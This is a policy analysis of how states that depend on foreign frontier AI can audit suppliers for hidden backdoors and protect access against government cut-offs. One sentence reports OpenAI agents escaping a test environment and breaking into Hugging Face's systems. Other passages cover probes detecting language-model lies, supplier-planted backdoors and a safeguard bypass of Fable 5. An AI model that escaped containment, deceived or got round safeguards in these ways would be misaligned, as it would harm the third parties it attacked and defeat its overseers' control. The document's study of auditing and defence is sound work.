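*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a system for auditing companies that train frontier models, mainly closed ones. Auditors would have deep access to non-public information, which they would use to verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against outside standards.

They want auditors to look at the whole company, because a finding can be correct about one system and misleading about the rest. A developer keeps many versions of a model, including some built for particular customers and some running in a customer's own data centre. Filters, system prompts and routing differ too. A clean audit of the flagship product is therefore weak evidence about a version the supplier adapted for Norwegian ministries. Norway would need to know which version and settings the auditor examined, and then check that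 its officials are getting the same ones.

The proposed audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. A backdoor planted by an outsider or a rogue employee falls under information security, but one planted by the supplier's management on its government's orders doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Auditors also verify specific claims, however, so a dependent state has a reason to make the supplier declare in writing that its models contain no hidden behaviour, a claim the auditor can then test.

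### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditor checks rather than takes on trust. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Main evidence | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on and off; token probabilities and visible reasoning; a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells it |
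| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of training data and logs; records of computing use; interviews across departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not deceiving it |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to weights and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
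| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independently chosen teams; short-notice inspections; hardware attestation; destructive tests of sample chips | That well-studied cryptography holds and nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat |

In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 the highest level that existing audits reached. In one of their few examples, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of 2026, with investment in standard methods and ways to protect company secrets. They suggested early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, at the earliest.

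This timetable matters because the lower two levels are designed to catch mistakes and negligence. They would suit a state that worries about poisoned web pages or sloppy control of the weights. A state that suspects the supplier itself needs an auditor who can detect deliberate deception, which begins at AAL-3. Even there, Brundage and colleagues give the example of finding that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size, and planting a backdoor by fine-tuning can take far less computing than any such threshold. They also say that AAL-3 can't rule out collusion between several parties, which would include a supplier acting with its own government. AAL-4 is meant to catch even fairly small hidden training runs. They compare it to verifying arms-control treaties, and they considered it infeasible when they wrote.

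### Whether more queries can replace access

A supplier that refuses to show its weights may offer an auditor more queries instead. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured when the extra queries would make up for the missing access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied each probe's depth of access to the audited model, its number of queries, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

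In the first task, the probe had to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups on average. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, each with five inputs and a known gap in treatment. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Among probes with at least 10,000 parameters, going from four queries to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing inside the classifier reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap can be calculated from the outputs alone. Language models are far more complicated than these classifiers, but the result suggests that a state checking for equal treatment should bargain for more queries before bargaining for weights.

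The second task was closer to what a suspicious state fears. The probe had to tell whether a developer had passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. Goyal and colleagues scored it by the chance that it would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. With only the model's final predictions, the probe scored about 0.5, however many queries it made. Access to the raw score behind each prediction raised this by 0.08 on average. Access to the layer of the network nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. An auditor with full access would therefore average about 0.69, which is better than guessing but leaves many manipulated responses undetected.

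The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A probe with 3,000 exchanges but no access to the model's internal layers scored 0.90 on average. It scored 0.92 with one internal layer and 100 exchanges, and 0.98 with one layer and 3,000 exchanges. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. A supplier might therefore give an auditor most of the benefit of internal access by revealing the activity of a single layer, without sharing the weights.

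These probes, however, had been trained on the same kind of lie they were tested on. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on familiar kinds of lies and 0.67 on new ones, and additional access sometimes made them worse. An auditor looking for a backdoor is unlikely to have examples of the attacker's deception, so 0.67 is the better guide. Even that may be too high for an ordinary audit, which would not have a large set of correctly labelled lies to train probes on.

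### Who audits now

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have tested models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers. Brundage and colleagues report that these tests uncovered safety problems, which the developers then fixed. Some developers have shown government institutes their models' reasoning and internal documents. As of December 2025, most other evaluators had the same access as any paying customer.

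AISI publishes research on the capabilities and safeguards of frontier models, as well as Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations. CAISI's most detailed public reports on named models are about Chinese ones. In late 2024, the two institutes published joint reports on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model that they had tested before release. Any state can read these reports and run the software. But a state that isn't a partner can't see what the institutes left out, and has no right to request a test in its own language or to receive a private warning.

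CAISI's work also depends on American priorities, and foreign ministries that rely on its reports have no vote on its tasks or budget. According to House Science Committee Republicans, the committee amended a bill in June 2026 to have CAISI assess trends in autonomous AI research. Another amendment would have authorised $100 million for the centre, but its sponsor withdrew it.

Ten members founded an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They develop and try out testing methods together, as in a multilingual exercise that Singapore led. Joining would help a small state learn how to test models, and might get its languages included in the tests. But membership does not give a state the right to inspect any supplier, and the network does not certify models.

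Private auditors depend even more on the supplier's goodwill. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR ran the only external investigation. As Goyal and colleagues describe it, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. A small state asking for a routine inspection should probably not expect better terms.

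Some developers are trying embedded evaluators, who work inside the company. Goyal and colleagues describe a trade-off between giving a few embedded evaluators deep access and relying on a larger body of outside auditors, who are more independent but see less.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union has an unusually strong legal right to inspect foreign models. Its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request technical access, including to source code. By the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to use these powers, and to fine developers, since August 2026.

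The EU's 2025 code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it commit to using independent outside evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, except in cases such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or when the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and fails to find one. Brundage and colleagues judge that the code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security. But the full reports go to the Commission's AI Office, so Estonia can benefit from them as an EU member, while Kenya cannot. Trade secrecy may also limit what is shared. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, points out that Article 78 of the Act permits disclosure only when it is "strictly necessary", without defining the phrase.

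In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers. Illinois was the first to require an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't start until 1 January 2028. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) adds that developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year will need an annual audit, and that California and New York have no equivalent requirement. As of December 2026, therefore, no American law on frontier AI requires developers to be audited.

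Foreign customers will be able to read some of what the Illinois auditors find. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers must publish a summary and a redacted report. The auditors will mainly judge whether a company has complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. They won't have to test whether its models treat foreigners equally.

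The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further by requiring annual audits of developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million. Developers that have spent at least $10 billion over the same period and have more than $5 billion in revenue would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department, and the verifier would report to the government at least every six months. The bill would override state laws on such audits, including the one in Illinois (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

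OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill since it was referred to committees on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills that committees had approved had reached the House floor by mid-September. In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as a proposal. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

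### When an auditor's own government wants the backdoor

Even a diligent auditor may be unable to report what it finds, and this could happen without anyone breaking the law. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed verifiers would assess "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines to exclude risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". This definition would exclude a backdoor that an American agency had lawfully ordered. It would also exclude most targeted espionage, because it covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

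If an auditor mentioned such a backdoor anyway, the developer could redact the passage to protect American national security. It would have to explain the redaction publicly and send the US government an unredacted copy. A ministry in Nairobi would then see only the redacted report and the explanation, while the US government, which might have ordered the backdoor, could read the full text.

The silence of American auditors is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, though this doesn't imply that they would conceal one or that one exists. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, approved the random number generator with the NSA's backdoor, whether or not its staff knew about it at the time. The position is probably no better for closed Chinese models, since Tran describes centralised monitoring under a state regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

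Britain depends on American models, so AISI has a stronger reason to look for an American backdoor. But Britain also relies on American intelligence. If AISI found a backdoor, Britain might prefer to settle the matter privately with Washington, and other users of the model might never hear about it.

Rules on how auditors are paid address a different conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors missed enormous frauds, as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients. They want someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3. The FRONTIER Act would let the developer pay, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Neither rule helps an auditor under a secrecy order. The auditor could regularly publish a statement that no government has restricted its report, and stop if one does, but a court might order it to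 keep publishing the statement.

### Pooled audits and mixed teams

Dependent states could reduce this problem by appointing a joint auditor. The Commission's powers already work somewhat like this for the EU's 27 members. A group without a common legal system would have to obtain access by contract, using its members' combined purchases as leverage.

States could afford thorough audits if they shared the cost. If an AAL-3 audit cost $5 million a year per supplier, auditing four suppliers would cost $20 million, or $1 million each for 20 states. Suppliers would also benefit, because each would face one inspection instead of 20. Tran argues that South Korea, Singapore and India are well placed to certify AI systems because they have technical capacity and ties to the two producer states. One of them might host the auditor, though those ties would expose it to pressure.

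The rules for publishing findings would matter as much as the choice of members. Suppose three national teams inspect a model and all find a backdoor, and each government has a 30% chance of silencing its own team. If any team may report alone, the finding stays secret only if all three governments suppress it, which has a 2.7% chance (0.3³). If the teams must agree on a joint report, any one government can block it, and the chance of secrecy rises to 66% (1 − 0.7³). These figures assume that the governments decide independently. Three allies that depend on the same producer state for their defence may well give in together, so the teams should come from countries with different alliances.

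A team that can report alone could make false or malicious accusations. The pool could require that team to hand over its evidence and have the other teams repeat the test within a fixed time. It would then publish the original finding whether or not the other teams agreed.

### Inspecting weights in a secure room

Suppliers' most serious objection is that an inspector might steal the model. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary access lets people extract training data or train an imitation of the model. The weights are even more valuable, and an inspection team drawn from several governments could include a spy.

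However, inspectors don't need to take the weights away. The supplier can load them onto isolated machines on its own premises, where inspectors use monitored computers and leave their own devices outside. Britain's arrangement for inspecting Huawei's telecom equipment followed a similar principle. Limiting how much data inspectors can take out protects the weights well, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Ten megabytes of test results could contain at most a hundred-thousandth of it.

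Know-how is hard to protect during an inspection, because a valuable training trick may fit on half a page. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing from company mergers, in which "clean teams" see a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions where they could use them. The supplier can also divide the work so that no inspector sees both the network's design and the training method. This also reduces the risk that an auditor who works for several developers will carry ideas between them. It won't satisfy a supplier that distrusts the inspector's government, since that government could debrief the whole team afterwards.

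Inspectors also need to keep their tests secret, because a supplier that can watch them can prepare its next model to pass. Secure enclaves, the protected areas of a processor used in confidential computing, could keep the weights from the inspectors and the tests from the supplier. OpenMined, a developer of privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and AISI on Nvidia chips, but only with small models that were not in commercial use. Enclaves would also bring back the problem of trusting an American chip maker.

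The supplier chooses which weights to bring into the room, so it could present a clean copy and serve a different one. To check this, inspectors can bring a random sample of the ministry's requests, with the settings used and the answers received, rerun the requests on the copy in the room, and compare the answers. They can also record that copy's hash to compare with later attestations.

Brundage and colleagues mention that export controls can restrict what foreign nationals are allowed to see, so a mixed team might need the producer state's permission as well as the supplier's consent, and could later lose that permission. Dependent states would do better to settle this in an agreement between governments before they rely on such inspections.

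Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors count a supplier's refusal of access against it unless there is a good reason, as financial auditors do when a company withholds evidence. A ministry can apply the same rule when it buys a model. It could specify the assurance level it requires for each use, ask to see the unredacted report, and keep the model out of its most sensitive work if the supplier refuses.

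## How access can be withdrawn and what promises against it are worth

Tests and audits help a state only while it can use the model. In June 2026, customers around the world lost access to two of the best models on the market in a single evening, although they had paid their bills and broken no rules.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and anyone could use it, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners who used it to find and fix software flaws. On Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United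 States, including its foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic shut down both models for everyone that day.

Americans lost access too because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A network address shows roughly where a user is, but the order covered a Canadian in Chicago and not an American in Paris. Many requests also reach a model through other software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* mentions companies' internal tools and autonomous agents, any of which a foreign employee or contractor might be using.

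Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes these as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Allied governments therefore still had neither model. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

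Trump administration officials and Anthropic disagree about how serious the danger was. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said this workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, and that Anthropic had not taken their concerns seriously. A source close to the company replied that the officials gave no details in their first call and asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

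Anthropic objected that the technique exposed no unusual capabilities. It had led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. The company argued that if such a narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model. It still added a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also causes harmless requests to be refused more often.

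Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic's test results are more detailed, but they come from the company whose product was at stake.

Neither explanation involves anything allied customers did, so they could not have prevented the withdrawal. They also had little reason to expect it. A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If so, a foreign ministry that asked about the model's standing in Washington on 9 June would have received a reassuring answer.

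### An old legal instrument with a new use

Lutnick's first letter was an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department can send these letters privately, without first publishing a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but Lutnick's covered every foreigner in the world.

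Lutnick cited a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation meant to keep American products away from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown calls applying these rules to AI models novel. The department had previously told companies that using software over the internet was not an export if no code or technology changed hands. A bill in Congress would give the department explicit power over remote access, which suggests it may not have had that power in June.

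Kessler also told Congress that is-informed letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. State and Defense, the departments most likely to speak up for an ally, may therefore learn of an order only after the supplier does.

The government can also restrict access without an order. On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI said it was limiting a new model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, identifies the model as GPT-5.6. Customers have even less to challenge under a request than under an order, because the supplier has formally made its own choice. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they do not cooperate with government reviews.

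### What customers could claim

Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without any contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Contracts usually excuse a supplier that stops service because the law requires it to. A customer might get back fees for the days without access, but probably not the cost of stalled work.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued the US government over its loss of access to Fable 5, which it claimed a contractual right to use, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It did not blame Anthropic, which it said had only obeyed the government's order. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's legal authority. Challengers have few other arguments, because the 2018 export-control law exempts these decisions from most of the ordinary court review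 of government agencies.

Legion dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes, so no court ruled on whether the order was lawful. A short cut-off may often end this way, because access returns before a judge decides and the customer loses its reason to continue the suit. A foreign ministry would have a weaker case than Legion, since American courts do not generally extend constitutional rights to foreigners abroad.

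### Other ways to lose access

In February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email account. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to his disconnection and had never stopped serving the court itself. In both versions, an official of an international body lost a basic work tool because of a US government decision.

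A supplier can also cut off access in response to sanctions from a government other than its own. In July 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara within days. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that it had paid for the services and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored them before the end of the month and said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU. The threat of a domestic lawsuit may therefore be useful when the supplier has a business to protect in the country and its own government has not ordered the cut-off. The threat would be much weaker against an American order backed by criminal penalties.

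Suppliers can restrict access through their own policies. OpenAI began blocking access to its programming interface from China and other unsupported countries in 2024. In 2025, Anthropic extended its regional ban to companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by entities in countries such as China. Friendly states can be affected too. In 2024, Meta withheld the licence for some of its open-weight Llama models from companies and residents in the EU, citing uncertainty about European regulation.

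**Insolvency.** Woodward and Rogoyski expect that another company would probably buy a failing frontier laboratory, but that prices and the pace of development would change. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company abandon contracts it has not finished performing if a court approves. The customer can claim damages, but usually has to wait alongside other unsecured creditors. Insolvency tends to give some warning, which a ministry can look for in a supplier's published accounts and fundraising.

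China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports.

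The Chinese draft would do almost the reverse of the American order in June, which stopped remote use. A ministry could keep using a Chinese service over the internet, but a supplier might need a licence to install a restricted closed model in the ministry's data centre. The ministry could keep using open-weight models it had already downloaded, but access to future ones would be less certain, since even simplified licensing lets officials refuse. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that Beijing might become less generous if, for example, somebody used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests.

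### The commitment problem

A producer state makes any promise of continued access while the promise is easy to keep, but the dependent state needs it most once that has changed. The producer state will keep the promise only as long as breaking it would harm its interests more than keeping it would.

Suppose that the producer state would lose 10 units in business and trust by cutting off an ally. In an ordinary year it would gain only 2 units, perhaps from a small advantage in trade talks. In a crisis it might gain 15, because it badly wants a concession or fears that a model will leak to an enemy.

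| Situation | Gain from cutting access | Cost of cutting access | What the producer state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 2 | 10 | Keeps supplying |
| Crisis | 15 | 10 | Cuts access |
| Crisis, with a treaty penalty of 3 | 15 | 13 | Cuts access |
| Crisis, with the same treaty and retaliation worth 4 | 15 | 17 | Keeps supplying |

Neither the treaty nor the retaliation would have been enough alone, but the treaty matters when the two are combined. A promise can therefore be worth having even if it would not stop a determined government.

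Years of uninterrupted access reveal little about what would happen in a crisis. Suppose a crisis has a 5% chance of occurring each year. A producer state that would cut access in every crisis still has a 60% chance of going ten years without doing so (0.95¹⁰). A ministry that initially sees a 50% chance that its supplier's government would cut access in a crisis should therefore lower that estimate only to 37% after ten years without a cutoff.

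It is hard to say how much a real cut-off would harm the United States. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, describes it as a nuclear option that would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time (Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*). The events of June 2026 suggest less harm, at least from a brief interruption. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, late that month. The comparison is imperfect because the order lasted less than three weeks and may not have been aimed at allies.

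Customers cannot punish a supplier much if they have no alternative. In an interview with Tom Reed, Leicht estimated that building a competitive frontier model would take a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years and about three million advanced chips, which the United States could refuse to sell them. The threat of leaving is more credible over a longer period, as Europe showed when it built Galileo rather than rely on American satellite navigation.

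The financial costs also fall on different people from those who make the decision. In June, the Commerce Department issued the order and Anthropic lost the revenue. The anger of American users, who had also lost the models, probably did weigh on officials. If suppliers learn to verify nationality reliably, the next order could leave Americans untouched, which would make it easier to impose and maintain. Dependent states should therefore be wary of welcoming nationality checks as a way to make cut-offs more precise.

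A dependent state can also keep a tested fallback model on its own hardware, which makes a threat to cut access less useful to the producer state for extracting concessions. But a fallback won't deter a government that cuts access because it fears what the model could do in the wrong hands, which was the stated reason in June.

### What a supplier can promise

A supplier can promise notice of its own decisions. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Suppliers retire models often, so customers can easily check whether they keep such promises. This promise did not help customers on 12 June, when Anthropic itself had only hours' notice. Leicht doubts that states should rely on standard access terms at all, because customers usually cannot enforce them and young companies keep changing their prices and products.

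Microsoft has made a stronger promise. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that in 2025, to reassure Brussels, the company pledged to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European cloud operations. The pledge does not bind the government, and Microsoft would normally have to obey the order during the case unless a judge suspended it. Customers cannot know how hard the company would fight such an order until one is issued. Until then, the best available evidence is its record in earlier disputes with governments.

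Contracts are more useful for limiting the damage. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available in June. A ministry that had a guaranteed right to switch to Opus 4.8 and had already tested it could have carried on with somewhat worse results. Greenberg Traurig warns that systems which automatically adopt a supplier's latest model may be especially exposed. A ministry that tests each update before adopting it avoids that exposure. A ministry can also rehearse switching models at any time, so the right to switch is one of the few continuity promises it can check in advance.

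### The agreement between Microsoft and G42

In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and the two signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, the only parties are the two companies, which consulted the American and Emirati governments when drafting it. G42 promised to meet security standards and comply with American export rules. Microsoft told Reuters that it could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, without relying on Emirati courts.

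The publicly described terms mainly protect the producer state. They assure Washington that its technology will not leak, but they include no public promise to Abu Dhabi that Washington will keep supplying it. Because G42 has to follow American export law, it would have to comply with an order to cut it off and could not take the order to arbitration as a breach.

The enforcement mechanism is still worth copying. Microsoft can observe compliance fairly easily because it has a seat on G42's board and works closely with the company, and a neutral tribunal can enforce a financial penalty for a breach. A dependent state could ask its supplier to accept similar enforcement. The supplier would deposit, say, $100 million with a bank in a third country, and the state would receive the money if access stopped for more than a week for any reason, including a government order.

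A supplier's promise to pay $100 million if access were cut off would work like insurance. If the supplier put the chance of a cut-off at 5% a year, it would want at least $5 million a year for taking the risk. The payout would help the state pay for a replacement service, and the supplier would have another reason to argue in Washington against an order to cut off access. But a US government that believed its security was at stake would hardly change its mind over $100 million of a company's money, and it might forbid the payment as well.

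### Trading data-centre capacity for access

Leicht favours economy-wide agreements between governments and suppliers. He distinguishes three risks. A supplier may raise its prices or withhold its best models, it may throttle access when computing power is scarce, or it may cut a country off altogether. A state can reduce the first risk by making its systems work with several suppliers' models. The second is harder to reduce, because nobody can stockpile AI output and a supplier can always blame a shortage.

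Compute-for-access deals address the second risk best, and the interview with Reed lists them as a near-term strategy. A country could offer sites, electricity and quick permits for data centres, and in return receive the same models on the same day as American customers, with a guaranteed share of the local computing power. The country has bargaining power because AI companies are short of places to build.

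A state can check in ordinary times whether a supplier is keeping a promise of equal treatment, which is not true of most promises about access. Officials can compare release dates, prices and usage limits with those in the United States, and test whether both countries receive the same model. The agreement could automatically reduce the supplier's tax relief or electricity allowance if its service to the country fell behind its service in the United States. To throttle the country's access, the supplier would have to do so openly or risk the country detecting it through its own measurements.

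These deals offer less protection against a cut-off. Suppose a tenth of a supplier's computing power is in the host country. If Washington ordered the supplier to stop serving that country, the host could switch off the electricity, and the supplier would lose a tenth of its capacity. That would be a serious loss while computing power is scarce, but it would fall more on the supplier than on the US government. The host would still have the chips, but no right to run the supplier's models on them. It would also have little leverage in the years before the data centres were finished, and might lose what it gained later if the supplier built enough capacity elsewhere.

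Larger political disputes can stall such agreements too. Leicht considers the UK–US Tech Prosperity Deal close to what he has in mind but notes that it had stalled. He also warns that the United States increasingly uses technology deals to win concessions in other areas. A country that gives up something unrelated in exchange for access should expect the producer state to ask again.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

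G7 leaders discussed the June cut-off when they met in Evian, France, a few days later. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) described a proposal to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban on foreigners. The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* reported that diplomats discussed the proposal mainly with Lutnick and had not settled whether the partners would be countries or companies.

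If Washington's partner is a country, all of that country's hospitals and small firms might be covered. If its partners are companies, Washington could keep supplying a country's largest bank while refusing its tax authority, and that country's government would have no standing to object.

The G7 leaders did not commit to any such scheme. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that their joint statement asked officials to study how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. RUSI found nothing conclusive in the results. The exemptions of 26 June show that a place on a list might be worth little, because Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". Removing an organisation would therefore not have counted as a breach.

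In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US government review new models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By 11 October it had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain is one of America's closest allies and has one of the world's most capable testing bodies, but its early access depended on a decision the White House could make and reverse within weeks.

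The main American offer to foreign buyers is an export programme that packages chips, cloud services, models and applications. In November 2026, the Commerce Department selected 33 groups of companies to take part. The groups receive government help with marketing (IANS, *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push*, 2026) and priority in export reviews (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). These benefits go to the sellers. They may help a buyer obtain a licence sooner, but they do not stop the government from withdrawing it later.

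Lawfare reports that when the department consulted companies about the programme, several asked what would happen if the US government disrupted or withdrew a service after a foreign customer had bought it. As of February 2026, the White House had offered no guarantee of uninterrupted access. Lawfare suggests adding clear terms on when the United States may suspend service, and rights that let a customer move its work to another supplier.

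Pax Silica's members undertake to "endeavor to provide access" for trusted partners, which does not guarantee access. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* describes a further declaration under the initiative, made in November 2026, that sets up five working groups to protect sensitive technology and supply chains.

Membership may also make it harder to prepare for a cut-off. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter telling signatories they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. The immediate target was a new Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a joint fallback model built by Europe, Japan and South Korea. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter.

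By December 2026, no public agreement obliged the United States to keep frontier models available to an ally. China had not promised continued access to its future models either.

The United States is unlikely to guarantee access unconditionally because, as *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* points out, it would not want to be locked into supplying a country that became an adversary. But a guarantee that excludes adversaries gives the customer little protection if Washington alone decides which countries are adversaries and can do so overnight.

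A narrower promise, such as the published criteria and advance consultation that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend, might be easier to obtain. The United States could also agree to involve the State Department in the decision and to let existing users keep the previous model while the two governments discussed the new one. Officials could check in ordinary times whether the criteria were public and whether the agreed contacts answered calls. In an emergency, Washington could still ignore the agreement, but it would have to override its own published procedure and diplomats, which would make a cut-off somewhat harder than it was in June.

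## Running the model on the state's own hardware

A state that runs a model at home needs such promises less. How much less depends on how much control the arrangement gives the state, which varies widely among the services that companies call "sovereign".

### Who controls what

A cloud company's sovereign region is a group of data centres on the customer's territory, usually with local staff. It keeps data in the country, and the company may let the state hold the encryption keys. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) notes that American cloud companies also offer confidential computing in countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa. But none of this gives the state control over the model. In June 2026, businesses that used Anthropic's models through the major cloud platforms lost access along with everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the order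 bound the model's supplier, whatever platform the model ran on.

A closed model can also run on a system with no outside connection. Google has sold its Gemini models this way since 2025, on Google Distributed Cloud. According to Google's documentation, the air-gapped version never needs to contact Google, and the customer can operate it or hire a contractor to do so. The weights are in the state's building, but Google uses confidential computing to stop the state from reading them. Microsoft announced in February 2026 that customers could run large models on a disconnected version of Azure Local, its cloud software for customers' own data centres. A supplier may not offer its best models offline, so a buyer should ask which ones are included.

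The French company Mistral publishes the weights of some models, such as Mistral Large 3, and licenses others for use on customers' own machines. A Norwegian ministry that chose Mistral would still have a foreign supplier, but one under French law.

| | Sovereign region | Closed model, disconnected | Open weights on state hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Held by the company | In the state's building, but unreadable | Held by the state |
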